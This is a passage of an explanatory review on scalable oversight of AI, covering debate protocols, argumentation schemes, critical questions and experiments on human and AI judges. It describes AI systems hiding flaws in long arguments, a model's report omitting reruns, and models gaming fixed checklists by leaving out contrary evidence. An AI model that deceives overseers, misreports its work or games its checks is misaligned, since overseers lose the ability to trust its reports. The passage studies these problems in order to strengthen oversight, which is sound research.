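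Asking critical questions about single steps doesn't solve this. Of the 64 claims, 63 are true, so the debater will have satisfactory answers about them. For the false one, the debater can respond with another layer of subclaims, and the opponent has no specific evidence against that claim.

A more promising question is whether anyone would have found a mistake in the argument as a whole if it had one. Walton asks much the same question about arguments from a lack of evidence. Nobody would have found a mistake in the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, because searching for the factors is hopeless, but someone would have found one in the honest argument, because the proof that the test works is far easier to check. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge might tell the two arguments apart this way, but they found no similar difference between honest and dishonest arguments about their physics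 problems. An expert may know from experience which approach to trust without being able to justify that to a layperson.

Honest arguments in these debates were also fragile. Barnes and Christiano show two that already had around 30 claims when less than half of the tree was complete. At the bottom of the tree, the two sides differed by at most a few percentage points, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. Ought's judges disagreed far too much to judge claims that precisely.

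The evidence for the problem is a set of worked examples by skilled debaters, so it shows that people can construct such arguments, but not how often AI systems would. Barnes and Christiano also say the problem doesn't affect arguments short enough for someone to check every step, or arguments robust enough that only many errors could overturn them.

### Rewarding justified doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round. In the last round, a person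 judges a claim small enough to check directly, and the prover gains or loses depending on how far, and in which direction, the estimator's probability was from the person's verdict. The prover can also earn rewards along the way by correctly predicting how the estimator's probability for a claim will conflict with its later probabilities for the claim's parts.

A one-round example shows why a prover no longer gains by hiding a flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and insists that 90% is too low. There is a 90% chance that the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1 (the difference between 1 and 0.9), and a 10% chance that it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average, the prover gains nothing. An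 honest prover who knew that all ten subclaims were true would gain 0.1 every time.

The example also shows the method's main limitation. The estimator can cast doubt on an honest argument by doubting each subclaim slightly, and the prover gains little by correcting each doubt. If a hundred subclaims must all be true, the estimator needs to doubt each by only one percentage point, and the honest prover gains just 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its hundred subclaims has a ρ of 100. If a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4.

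The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim, and the final human judgments must be correct. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, and the theoretical bound on how much more grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so each split must produce only a few subclaims. Developers must train both systems until neither can do much better by changing its strategy. If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even when that answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't tell true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

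A July 2026 version of the theory corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The guarantee is an average over many questions. It describes how rewards would shape the systems during training, and an overseer can't use it to confirm that the verdict on a particular report is right.

Nobody appears to have tested the protocol with human judges. In the first experiment on it, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used AI models for every role, including the judge. They trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) to debate questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the main claim, and the estimator rated nearly everything at about 50%.

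Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a gap between what the rules reward and what this kind of training can teach. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, so the experiment can't show whether the method is flawed or the systems lacked ability. They didn't get to test hidden flaws because the systems didn't learn even ordinary debates.

### Conclusions that survive a few errors

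Four of the six researchers behind the revised theory have since published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first system again splits its claim into subclaims. The second system can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first system loses, or pick a subclaim for the next round.

Their example is an AI system that claims most published papers in a field support its conclusion. How easily someone can catch a false claim depends heavily on how many papers the system says support its conclusion. The table shows this for a field with 99 papers, assuming that whoever checks a paper judges it correctly.

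| Supporting papers, according to the AI system | Minimum that don't, if its majority claim is false | Chance that one random check exposes this | Chance that ten random checks do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 96% |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 20% |

An overseer can use this reasoning without any debate. They can first ask how many of the supporting claims would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If 17 would have to be wrong, checking a random sample of ten is nearly as good as checking them all. If one wrong claim is enough, the overseer has to check every claim or find an argument that can tolerate more errors. This resembles the step in ACH where analysts look for the few items the result depends on, but it also lets the overseer work out how much checking is enough.

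The difference grows when papers themselves rest on further evidence. With three levels and 99 subclaims under each claim, a full check would cover almost a million claims at the bottom level. If ρ is 4 at every level, the second system has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a flawed claim in a single debate, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose one.

The new protocol covers the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees. They hold for each individual question, and each system's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's answers and no knowledge of how they judge. The paper contains no experiments.

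These methods still can't handle fifty-step chains in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a program such as Lean could check proofs, and that debate could deal with empirical claims, where evidence tends to accumulate and single errors matter less. No one knows how much real AI reasoning falls neatly into one of these groups. GPT-5.6 Sol's claim about its training method was empirical, but it depended on a single comparison of scores.

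### Scoring how many questions an argument answers

Other researchers have tried to build critical questions into the records that AI systems keep. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a standard format for recording an AI agent's reasoning. (This is a different project from the TRACE software that graders assessed in 2020.) Under their proposal, an agent may not store a memory or carry out a plan until there is a record of the claim behind it, with the type of argument, the evidence, the objections, whatever is missing, and a verdict.

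One of the scores in the record is critical-question coverage:

coverage = critical questions answered ÷ critical questions that apply

Chang and Chang demonstrate the format on an everyday argument: pupils who take music lessons do better in mathematics, so schools should fund music to raise mathematics scores. The procedure splits this into three claims. The first, that music pupils score higher, is provisionally accepted, provided the data support it. Judgment is suspended on the second, that lessons would raise scores, because parental wealth might explain both the lessons and the scores. The missing evidence is a randomised trial. The third, that schools should therefore fund music, is rejected, partly because nobody has considered alternatives such as extra mathematics tuition. The original argument's coverage is zero because it contains no answers to its critical questions.

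This adds to decomposed evaluation a verdict of "not yet", given with the evidence that would settle the matter, which is more useful to an overseer than a low rating. The format also saves resources, because the most resource-intensive stage, a debate between AI systems, happens only if an earlier check raises a serious problem and the stakes and budget justify it.

Coverage alone is a weak guide to an argument's quality. All six questions about the engineer Ines Moreau's testimony had answers, and one of those answers defeated the argument. The format records such failures separately, so a reader who looked only at the coverage score would miss them. Chang and Chang also acknowledge that their checks test a record's consistency, and that a system that invented its evidence could pass them all. Sol's write-up left out the reruns and might still have produced a consistent record.

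Chang and Chang support the proposal with worked examples, not experimental results. The figures in their other main example, about a rescue boat in a flood, are invented. They specify a benchmark but haven't run it, and they say their scores measure compliance with a stated policy, not how good the reasoning is. They do name results that would count against the design, such as a single request to a language model producing equally good records at a similar cost, or an agent required to keep these records making as many errors as one that isn't. They don't yet offer evidence that arguments with high coverage are correct more often than those with low coverage.

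## Having AI systems write or answer the questions

Asking critical questions about every step of a long report would take an overseer most of an afternoon. An AI system could do part of this work by identifying the scheme behind each step, writing the questions, or answering them, while the overseer still makes the final judgment. But the overseer then depends on the AI system doing its part well, and some parts are much harder to check than others.

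### Recognising the scheme

The scheme determines which questions apply, so misidentifying it undermines every later step. Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, note that telling Walton's schemes apart is very hard even for people with a background in linguistics, partly because real arguments leave so much unstated. One of their examples comes from a 2016 US presidential debate: "USA is in deep trouble. These countries, especially China, are giving incentives." Annotators classed this as an argument from cause to effect, although the speaker never states the general rule that links the two.

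Jacky Visser and colleagues published a decision tree in 2021 to help annotators by replacing one choice among dozens of schemes with a series of two-way choices. Annotators who use such trees agree with each other more often. Heinrich and colleagues tested whether a tree would also help language models, cutting it down to three questions that separate four schemes. If the conclusion is about a course of action, the scheme is argument from consequences. If not, and the argument explicitly mentions values, it is argument from values. Of the remaining arguments, those that rely on a causal relation are arguments from cause to effect, and the rest are arguments from example.

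The researchers compared using the tree with asking for the scheme directly. They gave GPT-4o-mini only instructions and examples, and trained BERT, an older and smaller model, on labelled arguments. Each figure in the table is the share of 40 arguments that the model classified correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

| | Direct choice | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, online debates on ethics | 65% | 45% |
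| GPT-4o-mini, presidential debate | 48% | 35% |
| BERT, online debates on ethics | 72% | 68% |
| BERT, presidential debate | 50% | 45% |

The tree did worse every time, though with so few arguments the smaller differences are weak evidence. One likely reason is that errors accumulate. A model that answers each question correctly 85% of the time will answer all three questions about an argument from example correctly only 61% of the time. The tree does show where a model went wrong, which was often at the last question.

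GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and today's models probably do better. Models had already scored almost perfectly on arguments that closely follow the scheme definitions, which suggests that missing premises are the main obstacle. An overseer could therefore tell an AI system to write out every premise of its arguments. But the system would then choose which premises to list, and a system that left its reruns out of a report could leave them out of the premises too.

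A model that recognises a scheme may still be unable to tell whether someone has used it well. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) had a language model write sound arguments with the same topics and schemes as fallacious comments on news articles. For example, if a fallacious argument about the climate cites a talk-show host, its sound counterpart might cite a climatologist. A detector trained on the original comments wrongly flagged 16.6% of the ordinary non-fallacious comments, but 58.9% of the sound arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy. It had learned to flag appeals to authority in general, including sound ones.

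General-purpose language models had a weaker version of the same tendency. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 24.1% of ordinary comments and 37.6% of the matched sound arguments, while Qwen3.6-27B flagged about a third of each. But when the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not which type of fallacy it contained, Sonnet flagged the matched arguments less often than the ordinary comments. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less accurate.

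An AI checker with this fault would object to nearly every expert citation or causal claim, sound or not. An organisation could detect the fault in advance by testing the checker on sound arguments of the same types as the flawed ones. Singh and colleagues found that existing tests rarely include such arguments. Annotators examined 183 supposedly valid items from four collections, and only three used the same type of argument as one of the fallacies.

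### Writing the questions

Once an argument's scheme is known, a program could copy out Walton's questions for it, but the questions are general, and someone still has to fit them to the case. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 13 teams built systems to do this. Each system read short passages from debates and wrote three critical questions about each passage.

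The organisers had 220 passages, each with about 22 questions that journalists who specialise in detecting misinformation had labelled as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question is useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage. In one passage, a speaker says that money didn't flow into industry because a form of capitalism wasn't generating "sufficient surpluses". One useful question is how to define and measure sufficient surpluses. Asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid under the journalists' rules.

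For the final test, the teams' systems wrote questions about 34 passages whose labelled questions the organisers had kept secret. Software compared each new question with the labelled ones and gave it the label of the closest match. If no labelled question was close enough, people judged the new one. The winning system produced 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6%). The organisers had also simply prompted two language models for questions, and the better one produced 54 useful questions.

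The winning system would have lost without the human judges. The software, which checked questions against the organisers' list, scored it at 50%, below several other entries, because many of its useful questions didn't resemble any on the list.

Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) describe the system that won the competition in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. One model wrote eight questions about each passage, four with the relevant argumentation schemes in its instructions and four without, and a second model chose the best three. The winning entry used GPT-4o for both steps. In earlier trials with smaller models, 62% of the chosen questions were useful when the system mixed the two kinds, compared with 57% with schemes only and 58% without schemes. Across the competition, Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that schemes tended to make questions more useful but also more alike, and one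 team complained that its questions had become rigid and formulaic.

Choosing among the questions was harder than writing them. In another trial with small models, Favero and colleagues compared three ways of picking three questions from the eight:

| How the three questions were chosen | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| At random | 56% |
| By a language model | 59% |
| By someone who knew the labels | 94% |

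The eight candidate questions almost always included three useful ones, but the model that chose among them did little better than chance. GPT-4o may choose better. If the model chooses poorly, the overseer has to sort good questions from bad ones, which takes up some of the time the AI system was supposed to save.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a later use of this design in teaching. In its chatbot, which helps students revise essays, several question-writers propose questions and a separate step picks one, favouring questions the student can answer without outside research. This suits a student questioning her own essay, but it would be a bad rule for an overseer. For example, "How many times did you run the training?" is a good question about GPT-5.6 Sol's report because the report doesn't contain the answer.

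The competition also counted a question as useful if it could expose a weakness, whether or not the argument had one. Nobody measured whether people who read the questions judged the arguments more accurately.

### Judging the replies

An overseer can know what to ask and still be unable to judge the reply. In the bakery example, the AI system attributed falling sales to a new supermarket. Suppose the overseer asks whether anything else had changed near the affected shops, and the system replies that the council's permit register lists no roadworks that month. The reply is specific, relevant and sourced. But the local water company can dig up a road in an emergency and apply for the permit later, so the register could be missing roadworks. An overseer who doesn't know this will be satisfied with the reply. Asking whether the register is complete only helps if the overseer can judge the next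 reply.

The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on aligning and controlling AI, lists as open problems whether people get better at telling a stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones when they can question it, and which questions work best.

A recent experiment shows how hard it is for people to judge explanations of things they can't check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates an AI model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different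 material alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% | 60% |

An argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Only the group that saw arguments on both sides rejected more than half of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that this is the only format that really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the full reasoning gave just as many correct verdicts. With about 200 verdicts per group, the difference between 54% and 60% correct could be due to chance. Even the best groups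 did only ten percentage points better than guessing.

Overseers may do better if they ask for the evidence itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers using either passages retrieved from the source or an explanation written by a language model. Both made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy, but people with the explanations were worse at spotting the AI's errors. So the overseer in the bakery example should ask for the register entries and the rules on who must apply for a permit, instead of a paragraph about why roadworks are unlikely. This gives the overseer, or a colleague who knows about roads, something to check, though it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

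### Nine models defend their moral reasoning

If people struggle to judge the replies, another AI model could do it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tried this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. Because there was nothing to mark the verdicts against, they scored how well each model defended its verdict when questioned. The procedure has four phases:

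1. The model gives its verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced beforehand from the justification it presents to the reader, and put each through the remaining phases.
2. A judge model identifies the main argumentation scheme, usually from a list of 13, and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score each answer on whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant, and whether they give enough reason for the conclusion. They also score the defence as a whole. If they disagree about whether it failed, a person decides.

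About 18% of the defences failed, meaning they received the lowest score on at least one criterion. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two-thirds of these failures. Each failed about half the time, while the other seven failed between 1% and 13% of the time. The answers were nearly always relevant, and those that failed did so because they didn't give enough reason for the conclusion.

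Weak answers were about as long as strong ones, but they contained roughly 50% more words like "might" and "could". Under questioning, models usually qualified their claims without giving them up, and they contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only about 2% of cases. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish evasive qualifications from justified ones. An honest adviser who learns of a good objection should sometimes become less sure, which could lower their score on these criteria.

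The comparison between reasoning and justification is more directly relevant to overseers. Each model whose reasoning the researchers could examine switched schemes between its reasoning and its justification on at least one dilemma in five. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. An overseer who reads only the justification might therefore ask how likely the predicted consequences are, even though the model had based its verdict on a value such as loyalty. The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend, possibly because a model defending it could see both texts. Overseers often can't see the reasoning, though. GPT-5.4's was encrypted, and for two other models the researchers had only a summary by the company that runs the model.

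The two judges agreed on 89.6% of the pass-or-fail decisions, but two judges who each failed 18% of the defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both a judge and one of the models tested, although GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often as Claude did. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the study can't show that verdicts with better defences are more often right, and a persuasive model might defend a bad verdict well.

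### When an objection helps a weaker judge

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used programming tasks and logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A stronger AI model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution alone. In debate, a second copy of that model decided for itself whether the solution was right and argued for that view. All the judges were AI models, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

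The critic's message resembles a critical question in what Godden and Walton call the strong sense, an objection that the questioner has to support. In one task, a program had to build a tree of n connected points with a given total. The total was calculated by counting the points at or below each point, then adding up the counts. The proposed program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge checked the task's examples, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1 and gave a test case of three points with a total of 3. The judge worked out that three points need a total of at least 5 and changed its verdict.

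The judge only had to check one small claim, without finding the flaw itself or knowing much about trees. Critics helped in this way in three of the five pairs of models that the researchers tested. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. It also shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts that rested on its own checking.

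| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with the critic's first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61% | 25% |

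In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judges largely stopped checking once there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating a critique as testimony instead of verifying it. One critic correctly objected that a program would fail when n was 0. The judge wrote a table of tests, including a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. The critics in these two pairs were also hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so they could help less. With only five pairs, we can't tell how much each of these problems contributed.

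Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the whole debate. An organisation could therefore get most of the benefit by asking an independent model for one objection, which would cost much less than a full debate.

Telling a judge to be sceptical is no substitute for structured questioning. The researchers' original instructions encouraged scepticism. Compared with simpler instructions, they made the judge reject many more correct solutions without catching many more wrong ones.

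A valid objection to the reasoning, whether it comes from a critic or a critical question, also doesn't always show that the answer is wrong. In pilot debates about olympiad mathematics, models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could refute a step, but the judge only had to say whether the answer was correct.

People also seem to benefit most when an AI system makes checking easier. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that AI hints improved people's judgment when checking the hint took less effort than doubting their own first answer, for instance because the hint narrowed a long text to one specific hypothesis. On tedious tasks, however, people used even wrong suggestions as a shortcut and skipped the careful work that would have given them the right answer.

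### When an AI system asks people questions

No published experiment appears to have given people scheme-based critical questions and measured how accurately they then judged AI arguments. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of questions and prompts.

The best-known of these is *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some received an AI system's explanation of whether the logic held, some received the same kind of information as a question, and some received no help. The people who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than the other two groups, even though the AI system's explanations were always right.

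This is encouraging, because a question leaves the person to do the last step of the reasoning. But those questions were based on a flaw that had already been located. An overseer's AI system may not have located the flaw, or may have written the flawed argument itself. Recchia and colleagues' participants were closer to the overseer's position, and they weren't more accurate when given questions that GPT-4 had written about its own answers.

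Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for software designers, takes up Danry and colleagues' idea but warns that measures against relying too much on AI can backfire. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. The researchers gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant that either answered directly or first asked two questions about the person's preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement.

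People who had answered questions spent less time checking the assistant's answer and more often accepted it unchanged, mistakes included. They were also more likely to miss a mistake on a matter the assistant had asked about. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether people wanted to install it themselves. An answer that respected this preference but missed the deadline would have been easy to accept. Zheng and colleagues had suspected that being asked questions makes people feel understood, and so less inclined to check.

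These questions were about what people wanted and didn't involve examining an argument. Still, an AI report that opens with thoughtful questions about itself could seem similarly careful, particularly if the system also answered them. An overseer would be safer answering the questions before seeing the system's answers.

Other researchers have put AI-written challenges next to AI suggestions. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI system, and short critiques of its suggestions led them to reflect more on their choices. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), von Davier and Forlizzi describe the evidence on AI and critical thinking as mixed. From their experience with a tool for interpreting art and another for privacy problems, they argue that challenges work better when they are specific to the subject and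 the user has to contribute something. Both papers rely on what users said and did, and neither shows that users' conclusions became more accurate.

Designers can also make people think before they accept AI advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and in 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Zheng and colleagues note that users tend to dislike interventions that encourage deliberation. More seriously, Bo and colleagues (cited by Palod and colleagues) found that several interventions made people rely less on a language model's wrong advice but didn't make their reliance more appropriate overall.

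### Training against a fixed list

If critical questions helped overseers reach better verdicts, developers might want to use those verdicts in training, by rewarding a model whose arguments pass. But a model trained on verdicts from a fixed list of questions may learn to satisfy the list. Suppose the list asks whether a source is an expert and whether other experts agree. The model can earn the reward by making better-supported claims, or by finding an expert who supports its claim and leaving out those who don't. Both approaches earn the same reward, and the second is often easier. Training also does nothing to remove flaws that no question covers, because they don't lower the reward.

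This argument rests on incentives rather than experiments, but some proposed scores look vulnerable. A model could raise Chang and Chang's coverage score, the share of applicable critical questions that an argument answers, just by adding a sentence for each question. Qualified answers tended to score lower in the work of Henselmans and colleagues, so training on scores like theirs could teach a model to hold its position when questioned and drop honest concessions along with evasive ones.

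One response is to vary the questions. Suppose 30 questions could apply to a report, each would expose a different flaw, and the overseer has time for six. Asking the same six every time would never expose the other 24 flaws, however large the penalty, while drawing six at random each time would give every flaw a 20% chance of exposure. Hiding a flaw would then lose the model reward on average if the penalty for being caught were more than four times the gain from going undetected. But random choice doesn't help with a flaw that none of the 30 questions covers, or with one that the model can explain away to an overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge its answer. The questions also have to differ in substance. Scheme-based questions tend to resemble each other, so Favero and colleagues' mixture of questions written with and without schemes may be useful here too.

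Developers could also add independent critics, which read the argument and raise whatever objection seems strongest, so the model being trained can't prepare for a known list. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped even though they were copies of the model they criticised. But a copy may miss the same flaws as the original, and training would then favour those flaws. If developers reward a critic whenever the judge accepts its objection, it may learn to raise plausible objections to sound arguments. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on their judges' verdicts, and they caution that better verdicts don't guarantee better-trained models.

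The remaining proposal is to use a diverse panel of judges. As with votes among people, this helps little if the judges make the same errors, and several versions of one model may all miss the same flaw. Henselmans and colleagues recommend at least four judges from different model families, although their aim is to make the ranking of models depend less on the choice of judges. Even models from different companies may share errors, since they learn from much of the same text. A developer can check for this by planting known flaws in sound arguments and counting how often the judges miss the same ones.
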